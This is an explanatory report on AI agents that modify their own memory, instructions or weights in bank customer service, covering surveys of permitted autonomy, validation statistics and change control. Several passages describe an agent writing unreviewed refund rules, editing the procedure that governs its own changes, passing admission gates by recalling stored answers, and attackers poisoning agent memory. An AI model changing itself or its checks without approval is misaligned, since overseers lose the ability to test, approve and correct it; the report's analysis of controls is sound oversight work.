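# Self-Modifying AI Agents in Regulated Customer Service: Compliance Objections and Accountability for Automated Decisions

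## How a customer-facing AI agent works and how it can change after approval

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a payment instruction, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Banks, insurers, brokers and health companies use agents to answer customers, and some firms let an agent settle a customer's case. Some of these agents can rewrite parts of themselves while in use, such as their instructions or their notes from earlier cases. Compliance staff, who check that a firm obeys the law and its own policies, commonly refuse to allow this without review. To judge that refusal, readers need to know what an agent consists of, who can alter each part, and what a firm ordinarily does before it changes a customer-facing system.

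Greg Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists conversational agents among the kinds that brokers are beginning to explore. These programs take a request in ordinary language, draw on several of the firm's systems and carry out the task. The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* describes a product from the Dutch software company Backbase, already in production at more than ten banks, that can block and replace a lost card or check a payment within one conversation. Each bank chooses the data and tools its agent can use, the actions it may take and the points at which a person must approve. PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026) reports that BMO, a Canadian bank, announced an agent in November 2026 to help its employees resolve credit card transaction problems.

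The firm runs all of these. Customers have also begun to use their own agents, personal assistants that can pay bills or cancel subscriptions. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank blocks such agents from acting on retail accounts. A bank cannot approve changes to a customer's assistant, so the dispute over self-modification concerns the firm's own agents.

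### A disputed card charge, step by step

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle disputed card charges, following steps similar to those in real products and published test environments. A customer writes that a streaming service billed her $60 after she cancelled. The agent checks her identity, then reads the records of her card account, the charge and any earlier disputes. It searches the bank's policy documents for the rules on subscriptions billed after cancellation, compares the facts with those rules, and asks her for whatever is missing, perhaps the cancellation email. Then it either calls the refund tool, which moves money, or records a refusal, and writes to her with the reason.

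*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated bank that illustrates how much work those steps can involve. The agent starts with none of the bank's rules and has to find them among 698 documents. An average task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten tool calls; the longest requires 33 calls. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the card's policy and transaction history together require the agent to cancel it. When correcting cash-back after a dispute, the agent must calculate the right reward itself instead of relying on the expected figure in the dispute record. A task counts as solved when the bank's database ends up in the right state. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can build such a support agent themselves, and in its banking task the agent must also give the customer every required fact.

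The harness is everything in the agent except the language model. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) includes in it the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), the accumulated memory, the skill libraries and the control code that connects them. The documents the agent looks up are also part of the harness. A version is one fixed combination of model, harness and settings, and a test result applies to the version that the testers ran.

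### What can change after launch

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) writes the state of an agent at step *t* as a tuple, θₜ = (Mₜ, Cₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ). M is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. C is the text-like material around the model: instructions, stored memory, worked examples and user profiles. T is the set of tools and skills, and W is the architecture, including the workflow that sets the order of operations. An evolution function *f* carries the agent from one state to the next. In general, parts of *f* belong to θ, so the agent can change the procedure by which it changes itself. At the bank, this would be the case if the agent were allowed to edit the instruction "record a lesson only after a supervisor has confirmed the outcome".

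An agent can have these parts without modifying itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by which internal states the system can modify on its own, from its own records and feedback, rather than by its components. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) identifies four directions of research, which cover self-made changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow. A bank also has to account for changes to the documents its staff maintain and to the model its supplier maintains.

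| What changes | In the dispute agent | Who usually makes the change | How fast it takes effect | Readable before-and-after comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | How the model reads a complaint and weighs the facts | Engineers, through further training; in some research systems, the agent's own training loop | Slowly, after a training run | No. The numbers differ, but nobody can read off what changed |
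| Instructions | "Ask for proof of cancellation before refunding" | Staff, or the agent if it has permission | From the next conversation | Yes, line by line |
| Memory | Lessons from earlier disputes | The agent, after a case | At the next search of the memory | Yes, if the store keeps old entries |
| Retrieved documents | The refund policy | Staff who maintain the knowledge base | At the next search | Yes, if the firm keeps old copies |
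| Tools | The refund function and its limits | Engineers; some agents write their own | When the tool goes live | Yes, for code the bank holds |
| Workflow | Which checks run, and which cases go to a person | Engineers, or an automatic optimiser | On deployment | Yes, where the bank stores it as code or settings |
| Supplier's model | The model behind the supplier's interface | The supplier | On the supplier's schedule, possibly without notice | No. The bank can only compare answers |

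Changes by staff are the familiar kind. Lunar, a digital bank, trains no models of its own and instead continuously updates the knowledge base that its AI uses, its technology chief Rolf Njor Jensen says in Realtid's *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga*. Such an edit can change what an agent is able to do, which its author may not expect. In the simulated bank that Shi and colleagues built, 51 tools appear only in the documents, and the agent cannot use one until it has found the page that describes it. Anyone who edits such a page can give the agent a tool that moves money, or take one away.

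A self-modification is a lasting change to the harness or the weights that the agent, or an automatic process, makes during use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, show the most likely form of it in a bank. They gave an agent in the same simulated bank a memory and left the model's weights alone. After each case the agent receives a verdict, right or wrong, and in one variant the correct sequence of actions as well if it failed. It then writes one rule of the form WHEN this situation, THEN this action. The memory system is a shared one, so a rule from one conversation is open to every agent connected to it, in later conversations with other people. Automatic processes reject low-value entries, merge duplicates, prune old rules and derive new ones by generalising over clusters, and no person curates any of it. The appeal is easy to see. With corrections, one model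 solved tasks at 2.6 times the rate it managed without memory, and a stronger model went from 24.8% to 39.7%. (The authors' company makes the memory system, and the verdicts in the simulation were always accurate, which a bank's would not be.)

Suppose the dispute agent works this way and refuses the $60 refund because the customer has no cancellation email. A reviewer overturns the refusal, and the agent writes this rule: WHEN a merchant bills after a cancellation, THEN refund without asking for proof. The reviewer may have relied on facts specific to that case. The agent still applies the rule to the next customer with a subscription complaint, though nobody at the bank wrote it and possibly nobody has read it.

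Agents that rewrite their own weights are a more distant prospect for most firms. Retraining a model after every session is prohibitively expensive, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, and training on a few recent conversations is known to erode general abilities. Tablan and colleagues add that every weight update needs new evaluation and safety tests. Weights are also a poor place to store facts that go out of date. In one analysis in *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026), a model trained to call certain software functions got 96.5% of the calls right, but only 54% after the functions were renamed. If a bank renamed its refund function, it could correct a short memory entry within minutes.

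Compliance staff care about the last column of the table because a reviewer needs a specific change to examine. For this reason, *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) proposes that lenders let an agent edit its harness but never its weights. A harness edit is a difference between the old and new text of a named component, and the firm can undo it by restoring the old text. A weight update is continuous and does not break down into named changes. The argument seems right for any single edit, but it is weaker for a memory of several thousand rules, because a reviewer could read each new entry and still not foresee which ones the agent will retrieve together in a given dispute.

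Akhtyamov acknowledges that the proposal does not cover provider updates. A provider is the company that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is the firm that uses it on its customers. The bank deploys the dispute agent, but a software vendor may have built it, and a separate laboratory may run the underlying model. A bank that builds its own agent is both its provider and its deployer, but still depends on another company's model. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, lists as a risk that outside suppliers may change the model underneath a service without adequate notice. The bank's refusal rate could then shift in a week when no employee or automatic process had changed the agent.

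Akhtyamov names some precautions a deployer can take: fixed model versions and settings, stored copies of what each tool returned, and canary probes, which are unchanging test questions that the firm regularly puts to the agent to see whether its answers change. The firm needs the supplier's cooperation to fix versions but not to run canary probes. However, the probes reveal a change only after it has happened, and only if it affects the answers to those questions.

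Outsiders can also change an agent. The Financial Stability Board describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious data in an agent's knowledge base to influence its behaviour over time. An attacker has an obvious way to do this if the agent writes its own lessons from conversations with the public.

### What makes a deployment regulated

The rules that apply depend on the firm's activity, whatever technology it uses. Ruppert reminds brokers that FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral and that they still apply when a firm uses generative AI. Lending, payments, insurance claims, investment advice and health coverage are regulated because a wrong decision can deprive a person of money, a home or medical treatment, and because the customer usually cannot easily check the firm's reasoning. The dispute agent falls under payments, but the same software would attract far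 less regulatory attention if it only answered questions about branch opening hours. Some activities also carry duties specific to AI. For example, Akhtyamov notes that the European Union's AI Act classes the assessment of a person's creditworthiness as high-risk.

It also matters how much the agent is allowed to do. It can answer a question ("You have 60 days to dispute a charge"). It can recommend a decision, such as a refund, which an employee grants or refuses after reading the file. Or it can make the decision itself, so that the refund is paid or refused with no employee involved. Firms set different limits. At Lunar, 80% of customer sessions end without a human, Jensen told Realtid, but people control the critical steps, particularly in money-laundering checks. Capital One lets its Chat Concierge book appointments but is not rushing to deploy agents for credit decisions, according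 to Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven*.

These categories can overlap. A customer who reads "charges like this do not qualify for a refund" may give up, and the answer then has the same effect as a refusal, even if the bank's records show only a question and a reply. Similarly, a recommendation that employees accept every time works much like a decision.

Firms usually keep an agent from making decisions itself by requiring human approval, meaning a person's consent before an action or a change takes effect, unlike monitoring, which happens afterwards. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026 asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For the dispute agent, a trigger might be any refund above $500 or any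 refusal to a customer who has reported fraud. These triggers cover the agent's actions. The firm decides whether they also cover the agent's edits to its own memory, a question that is easy to overlook.

### The ordinary machinery of control

Large financial firms commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first is the business unit that runs the system. At the bank, this is the card-services department, which owns the dispute agent and answers for its results. The second is compliance and risk staff, who do not run the agent and independently assess whether it treats customers properly, uses sound data and performs as the business unit reports. The third is internal audit, which checks that the other two have done their work. The Financial Stability Board calls it essential that those who test, evaluate and audit a system stay separate from those who develop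 it, and that they have the skill and standing to challenge the developers.

Validation is an independent check that a system is sound and fit for its stated use. For the dispute agent, a team that did not build it might run it on several hundred past disputes, compare its refunds and refusals with the correct ones, look for groups of customers it treats worse, and write down the uses for which the results hold. According to the Financial Stability Board, some banks also certify agents, which means they review an agent, approve it within defined boundaries, and record its status and permitted scope in an inventory. Validation results describe the agent as it was when the team tested it. According to the final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the "actions and capabilities of agents can also change over time", especially with new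 tools or prompts.

A firm uses change control to move from one validated version to the next. Somebody describes the change and the reason for it, somebody tests it, a person other than its author approves it, and the firm records it and keeps a way to reverse it. Suppose a product manager at the bank submits a written request for the agent to stop asking for the cancellation email. A tester runs the new instruction against old subscription disputes and finds, say, that refunds to people who never cancelled go up. A risk officer decides whether saving customers' time is worth that increase. If the officer approves, the new instruction goes live on a recorded date and the old one stays on file. The rule the agent wrote for itself from the $60 dispute makes the same change to the bank's practice, but it goes through none of these steps unless the bank has built them into the memory system.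 How large a change must be before the law requires a new assessment varies by jurisdiction.

A regulator is a public authority, or a body with delegated powers such as FINRA, that sets rules for an industry and can penalise firms that break them. An examiner works for a regulator and inspects particular firms by reading files and interviewing staff. Internal auditors are the firm's own employees, normally with a direct line to its board, while external auditors work for an independent company that the firm pays. An examiner at the bank might pull the file on one refusal from the previous March and ask which policy the agent applied and who had approved it. To answer, the card-services department would need the agent's instructions, memory and model as they stood on the day of the refusal.

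## What firms report about the autonomy they allow

Regulators, consultancies and software vendors surveyed firms about AI agents in 2026, and their figures for agents with some form of autonomy range from 2% to 93%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded and who answered them. The surveys give a fair idea of what firms let agents do to customers, but they are less useful for judging whether firms let agents change themselves, because the questions about autonomy cover an agent's actions.

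### What firms in the UK and Hong Kong let agents do

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK financial firms, published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Of all 196, 86% use AI, compared with 75% of respondents in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises care with that comparison because the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and adds that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector.

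DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms also reported how much freedom their agents have, and each firm could report more than one level. The last column of the table below applies each level to the hypothetical bank's dispute agent.

| Level of autonomy | Share of the 105 firms | What the dispute agent would do |
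|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | Recommend a refund, which an employee grants or refuses |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% | Pay any refund under $50 if the customer has a cancellation email |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | Handle the case alone, but wait for approval above $500 |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | Start and finish cases with limited real-time human involvement |

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. At the rest, a person does not necessarily approve almost every decision, because nearly half of the firms have agents that act within predefined rules. Such an agent may pay a refund without asking anyone if the case fits the rule.

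Few of these agents deal with customers so far. DIGIT reports that 16% of the firms use agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. Counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve customer outcomes. The true figures may be a little higher, because firms have some reason to describe themselves as careful when answering their own regulator.

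Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in the previous survey, of 118 firms in 2024, 2% of AI use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. The 2% in the 2026 survey is a share of firms, so the two figures do not show that the level of autonomy stayed the same.

The levels in the table, like the approval triggers described earlier, cover an agent's actions, not its edits to itself. An agent that only recommends refunds is at the lowest level no matter how often it rewrites its own memory, so the 2% is not an upper limit on how many agents modify themselves.

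Hong Kong's figures come from a smaller and more select group. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the city's securities regulator, surveyed 20 large financial firms with 78 affiliated licensed corporations in July and August 2026. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that 30% use agentic AI in their operations and another 25% are piloting it. All the percentages in HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a Chinese-language report on the survey, are multiples of five, which suggests the SFC counted the 20 firms and not their affiliates. If so, 30% is six firms. The main uses were information retrieval, drafting, software development, operational workflows and some trading-related work. HK01's list does not include answering customers.

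A broader Hong Kong study, carried out by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research between January and July 2026, found less adoption. Zhou (2026) reports in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* that 13% of financial institutions had implemented agentic AI and 56% planned to. Firm size probably explains much of the difference. AI use was similarly concentrated in the UK survey, where ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported.

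### Controls before and after launch

Firms in the UK survey report more checks before an AI system goes live than afterwards. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that human approval, pre-deployment review and vendor due diligence were common. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide AI policy, but only around half reported each of ongoing monitoring, data leakage tests and periodic reviews.

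Agents modify themselves after launch, when these controls are weakest. The FCA has seen some firms fail to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

Banks in other countries report similar gaps. FT Longitude, a research company, worked with the software companies SAS and Microsoft to survey 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 19% of the banks monitor in real time for model drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour or accuracy, and that 42% have no defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses its limits. Of the leaders, 92% said that at least one language model at their bank was built or runs outside the formal governance framework. SAS sells risk and compliance products, so it benefits from findings like these. Still,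 the 92% figure is a reason not to treat a firm's written policy as proof of what its systems do.

Third-party AI systems are harder to check. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. This matters because third parties supply 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rate as highly material, meaning roughly the most important ones. Legal 500 reports that 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms for these highly material third-party systems.

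Firms now try to control provider updates by contract, and Lewis Silkin lists change management and model updates among the terms they negotiate. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that a workshop on supplier concentration named contagion and disruption from model updates as one of five key risks. Three companies account for 54% of the model-supplier relationships that UK firms reported, so one update could alter agents at many firms in the same week.

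### EY's 41% and the UK's 2%

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings*, published on 3 December 2026, reports a much higher figure, with 41% of organisations letting agents make or approve material business decisions. EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in 17 sectors and 25 countries between 17 July and 19 August 2026. EY sells audit and consulting services and advises firms on controls, so it has something to gain from a finding that firms delegate a lot and control little.

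The two figures can both be right, but the difference in who was surveyed explains almost none of the gap between them. EY surveyed only organisations that already use agents, whereas the UK percentage covers all firms that answered in full. Restricting the UK figure to the 80% of firms with agents raises it only from 2% to 2.5%.

The range of sectors probably matters more. EY's sample includes government bodies and companies well outside finance. A retailer that lets an agent reorder stock may well call that a material decision, even though no customer loses money if the agent gets it wrong.

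Wording seems to explain most of the difference between the EY and UK results. A leader can answer yes to EY's question if one agent approves one kind of important decision within tight limits. The UK regulators' top category requires an agent that starts and carries out actions with limited real-time human involvement. A bank whose dispute agent pays small refunds under a fixed rule could reasonably answer yes to EY's question without placing itself in that category. The UK's 46% for actions within predefined rules may be the closer match to EY's 41%.

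A gap remains even where the questions are most alike. In EY's sample, 21% let agents initiate financial transactions, while no more than 9% of UK firms expected to let them start payments. The comparison is loose because EY's phrase could cover paying a supplier's invoice, but the gap is consistent with finance being more cautious than other sectors.

Other surveys show how much one word can change the result. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK, presumably because the UK figure counts only "broad" autonomy. Fortune (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, sponsored by the automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services, in which only 6% of companies *fully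 trusted* agents to run core processes on their own.

| Reported by | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | 105 UK financial firms | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Fortune | 603 business and technology leaders, July 2025 | Companies that fully trust agents with core processes | 6% |
| The Standard | 20 large Hong Kong financial firms | Firms that use agentic AI in operations | 30% |
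| EY | 1,754 leaders at organisations with agents | Organisations where agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
| CIO Dive | Financial firms with agents | Firms that give agents autonomy | 93% |

### Evidence from compliance staff

The claim that compliance staff would refuse a self-modifying agent is an inference from the low figures for autonomy and from worries that risk and compliance staff have voiced about related matters. None of these figures measures how many would refuse.

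The closest evidence is KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, which draws on interviews with 20 compliance operations leaders at US banks in the first half of 2026. KPMG writes that a model which adapts to new data can give inconsistent outputs, which makes it "incredibly difficult to build rigid policies and controls around it". This is KPMG's own statement, not a quotation from an interviewee, and KPMG sells continuous monitoring as the remedy. The interviews were about financial crime, where staff investigate suspicious transactions, and not about customer service. The article also describes agentic AI as continuously learning by nature, which is wrong for an agent with a fixed model and harness, so the interviewees may have been thinking of agents in general when they urged caution.

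One interviewee insisted that a computer cannot be the last actor on the record of a decision about a suspicious activity report, the notice a bank files with the authorities when it suspects a crime. Another said that AI has to go through validation, testing and governance. Both statements would count against an agent that rewrites itself without review, but neither refers to such an agent.

UK evidence is similar and just as indirect. The Bank of England (2026) summarised three roundtables that it held in late 2025 with smaller and UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. Participants said that second-line risk functions approach AI with caution, which may delay deployment, but disagreed about whether that caution was excessive. They suggested that it came from a shortage of AI skills and a wish to demonstrate compliance comprehensively. Several participants also thought that the traditional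 way of validating a model, by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, could not last as agents spread. Hiring would ease the skills shortage but not the wish to demonstrate compliance, which is directly relevant to an agent whose rules change after testing.

IT-Online reports that 36% of the banks in the FT Longitude survey continuously retrain or update their AI models, which it lists as a shortcoming because the number is too low. This appears to contradict the inference, since some banks already accept frequent change. But the figure covers conventional predictive models as well as language models, and it probably includes banks whose engineers retrain a fraud detector every night under an approved procedure. It doesn't show how many banks let an agent's own edits take effect.

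### Other reasons for keeping autonomy low

Firms might restrict agents for reasons that have little to do with compliance, such as cost. In a PwC survey of more than 1,000 senior executives at US financial firms, 77% said that most of their AI investments were not producing measurable returns, according to Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms face AI workforce gap as job cuts loom* (2026). The SFC's respondents also named cost and uncertain business value among their practical difficulties.

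Cost alone does not explain the UK pattern well, though. Four in five of those firms have already paid for agents, but they withhold authority over payments and customer outcomes. A dispute agent that is allowed to pay refunds needs little more software than one that recommends them. The extra expense lies in testing and documenting it, so much of the cost comes from satisfying compliance. At a model risk roundtable summarised by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), firms described validating AI outputs as resource-intensive and reported significant increases in headcount to meet UK supervisory expectations on models. Record-keeping adds to the cost. Sing Tao Headline's *逾九成港企已应用多步骤AI* (2026) reports a survey by Sumsub, a vendor of verification software, in which half of Hong Kong companies across all sectors named the cost of making AI actions traceable as a main concern.

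Doubts about reliability are a stronger rival explanation. In EY's survey, 55% of leaders put agents' reliability or judgment among their top three barriers to deployment, and 99% reported at least one issue or near miss in the past year. EY did not measure severity, and the count includes wrong actions that were blocked in time. These doubts explain why firms let agents draft messages before they let them move money. They also overlap with the compliance objection, since a risk officer who refuses a self-modifying agent would probably cite reliability too. The two concerns lead to different decisions only when an agent's change improves its test results. A firm worried only about reliability should then accept the change, whereas a firm worried about review would still want somebody to approve it. The published figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of firm.

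Vendors also impose limits. DIGIT reports that 40% of UK respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on third-party AI, and 34% cited limited transparency. The Bank of England's roundtable participants also cited slow contract negotiations and data protection assessments. A bank whose supplier sells only agents with a fixed memory will have no self-modifying ones, even if its compliance staff would allow them. Still, firms depend on outside suppliers for more than half of their most important AI systems, so limited transparency has not stopped them from buying.

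It is less clear that regulators' demands explain the caution. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that relying on a person to oversee every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (CNA, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said much the same about reviewing every intermediate step. KPMG's interviewees nonetheless treat a human final decision as a regulatory requirement in their field. Firms may be influenced more by what they believe their examiners will accept than by senior regulators' speeches.

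Only 6% of EY's respondents could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Of these, 54% trusted agents to carry out financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation. Firms may loosen their limits on agents once they can catch errors, or firms that already trusted their agents may have invested more in running them.

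## Why a change without review undermines a firm's evidence

A firm that lets an agent deal with its customers must be able to show that the agent treats them correctly. If the agent modifies itself without review, the firm's evidence for this is weaker in five areas: test results, independent approval, feedback from complaints, equal treatment and the explanation of past decisions. The arguments differ in strength, and some also apply to agents that never change.

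### Test results and approvals belong to a version

When the hypothetical bank validates its dispute agent, it tests one version, and a risk officer approves that version for a stated use. If the agent then adds its own rule to refund subscription charges without proof, the next customer deals with a version that nobody has tested or approved. The bank's validation report describes the earlier version, which is no longer running.

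A change can invalidate the approval and leave the test results standing. Suppose an engineer raises the agent's refund limit from $50 to $500. The agent may judge disputes as accurately as before, but a single mistake can now cost ten times as much, and the officer approved the smaller risk. The law firm Steptoe makes a similar point in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026): new authority or new access to customer data may alter an agent's risk even if the model stays the same. The framework it describes is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of US national banks, wrote for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.)

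Another law firm's account, Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), adds that a bank may document an agent's purpose in testable terms before launch and again after a material change. Examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, so the bank could be at fault over the new refund rule even if every customer who benefited deserved the money. The OCC's wording is permissive, and the framework imposes no new requirements.

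Evidence about a fixed agent also goes out of date, because merchants redesign their cancellation pages, fraudsters find new stories, and legislators change the time limits for disputes. A clean test from March is weaker evidence about the same agent in October. Industry bodies and risk specialists accept this. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, told the Financial Stability Board that approval before launch is not enough for systems whose capabilities may change afterwards. For the same reason, *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* (Damle, 2025) calls for recurring oversight instead of one-time audits.

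The reply is correct, but it supports regular retesting, not unreviewed change. A bank that freezes its agent knows it is still using the agent it tested, so it only has to check whether outside conditions have changed. If the agent also rewrites itself, a shift in the bank's results could come from the agent or from outside conditions, and the bank will find it harder to tell which.

### How many cases a version needs

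A firm can calculate how much evidence a version needs. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the agent reaches the wrong outcome. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

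Suppose the bank wants to show that the dispute agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of cases. It needs about 3,000 cases without a failure (3/0.001). At 500 cases a day, that takes six days if employees check every case, but at ten minutes per case, each day's checks take 83 hours, the work of about ten full-time employees. If the bank checks a random 5%, or 25 cases a day, it needs 120 days.

| Time before the agent changes | Upper bound if the bank checks all cases | Upper bound if it checks 5% |
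|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.6% | 11% |
| 1 week | 0.09% | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 120 days | 0.005% | 0.1% |

(All figures assume no failures. With only 25 cases, 3/*n* gives 12%, and the exact figure is 11%.)

Only the first row ever applies to an agent that rewrites itself every day. Even if the firm checks every case and finds no failures, the agent's live record cannot show that its failure rate is below 0.6%, or three customers a day.

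The six days and 120 days are also minimums, because even a good agent will usually fail at least once during the test. A version that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the rate the bank allows, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean cases in a row. After one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the bank needs about 4,740 cases, or 190 days at 25 a day.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, most of which make the agent look more reliable than it is. It treats disputes as independent, but often they are not. If they arrive in groups of ten about the same merchant, and the agent gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, 3,000 cases carry only as much information as 300, and the bound rises to 1%. The calculation also assumes that the people who check cases catch every error. If they catch half, the bank needs twice as many cases. Next month's disputes must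 also resemble this month's, and checkers must be able to tell within the period whether a decision was right. A refund to a dishonest customer may look fine until the merchant produces its records weeks later.

The bank chose the 0.1% target itself, and a firm could reasonably choose a looser one. An upper bound of 1% takes 300 clean cases, which an agent with 500 fully checked cases a day can collect in one day. Banks also accept much weaker evidence about their manual processes. According to Mondaq's *Risk Management Optimization*, testers check ordinary controls monthly, quarterly or annually, typically on a small sample such as 25 files. A clean sample of 25 is compatible with a failure rate of 11%. The calculation therefore rules out daily change only where a firm also claims that serious errors are rare, as it would want to for refused loans or insurance claims.

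### When old evidence carries over

After an edit, a firm's old results still hold for cases that the change cannot affect. If the bank records which rules the agent retrieves for each dispute, and a new rule about subscriptions is never retrieved in lost-card cases, the evidence on lost cards still holds, provided that the model and settings are the same.

The bank can also replay old disputes through the new version and compare the outcomes. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the share of cases in which the outcomes differ. Suppose the bank has shown with 95% confidence that the old version fails in under 0.1% of cases, and a replay of 3,000 disputes gives the same outcome every time. By the rule of three, the bank can be 95% confident that outcomes differ in under 0.1% of cases, and so at least 90% confident that the new version fails in under 0.2%.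 No employee needs to judge whether the outcomes are correct, because the comparison only tests whether they match.

The allowance grows if the bank compares each version only with the one before it. After ten such changes the bound is 1.1%. The bank can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it properly validated, but the bound then stays low only while the agent decides nearly every case as it did when it was validated. The evidence carries over to the extent that the agent has learned nothing that affects outcomes. If the agent has learned something, and the replay changes 40 outcomes out of 3,000, a person still has to review those 40 cases. That takes about seven hours, far less than checking all 3,000.

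Supporters of self-modification can go further and automate the test with an admission gate, which a proposed change must pass before it is deployed. If the bank has 3,000 old disputes with known correct answers, a gate can run them overnight, which removes the six-day wait. This is the best answer to the arithmetic, but it has limits. Old files contain no reply to a question that only the new version asks. An agent that has already stored lessons from those disputes may pass by recalling them. The guarantee also weakens with repeated attempts. A version that fails in 0.1% of cases has a 5% chance of a clean run, so an agent that submitted such a version every day would get about 18 of them through the gate in a year. Controlled experiments with and without such gates give a better idea of how much they help in practice.

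### The author of a change should not approve it

Banks have long required a second person to release large payments, partly to prevent theft and partly because people overlook their own mistakes. An agent doesn't gain personally from theft, so only the second reason clearly applies. If the agent misread the overturned refusal behind its refund rule, the same model will probably misread it again when it reviews the rule.

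A reviewer's value depends on how much its errors overlap with the agent's. Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed rules are bad. A reviewer that misses one in five of these lets through bad rules equal to 1% of all proposals. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots and misses four in five lets through 4%, which is hardly better than no review. Using a second model as the reviewer does not guarantee that its errors will be independent of the agent's, particularly if both models come from the same supplier.

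Approval records also lose their value as evidence when the approver is not independent. In *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring advises banks that records of approvals and interventions can help show that human oversight was effective. If an agent approves its own edits, the log may be complete and accurate, but it does not show that anyone could have stopped a bad edit.

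This argument does not require a person to approve every change. GFMA objects to wording that would require human oversight in all circumstances, and it suggests that automated controls, independent testing and comparison with other models may be enough for low-risk and internal uses. It would also let business units test such systems without the second line. Compliance staff can accept much of this. An admission gate can be independent of the agent if another team writes the tests, picks the cases and sets the pass mark, and if the agent cannot read or edit any of them. It loses that independence if the agent can change the procedure by which it changes itself, which some self-evolving systems allow. The OCC is more demanding for high-consequence uses, and Mayer Brown lists more independent validation and more direct human oversight among the measures that such uses may warrant, so a $60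 refund need not go through the same approval as a refusal of health coverage.

### Complaints show only some of the mistakes

An agent that learns from its mistakes needs feedback on them. A bank hears about some kinds of mistake far more often than others, because customers have a reason to complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but not when they get one by mistake.

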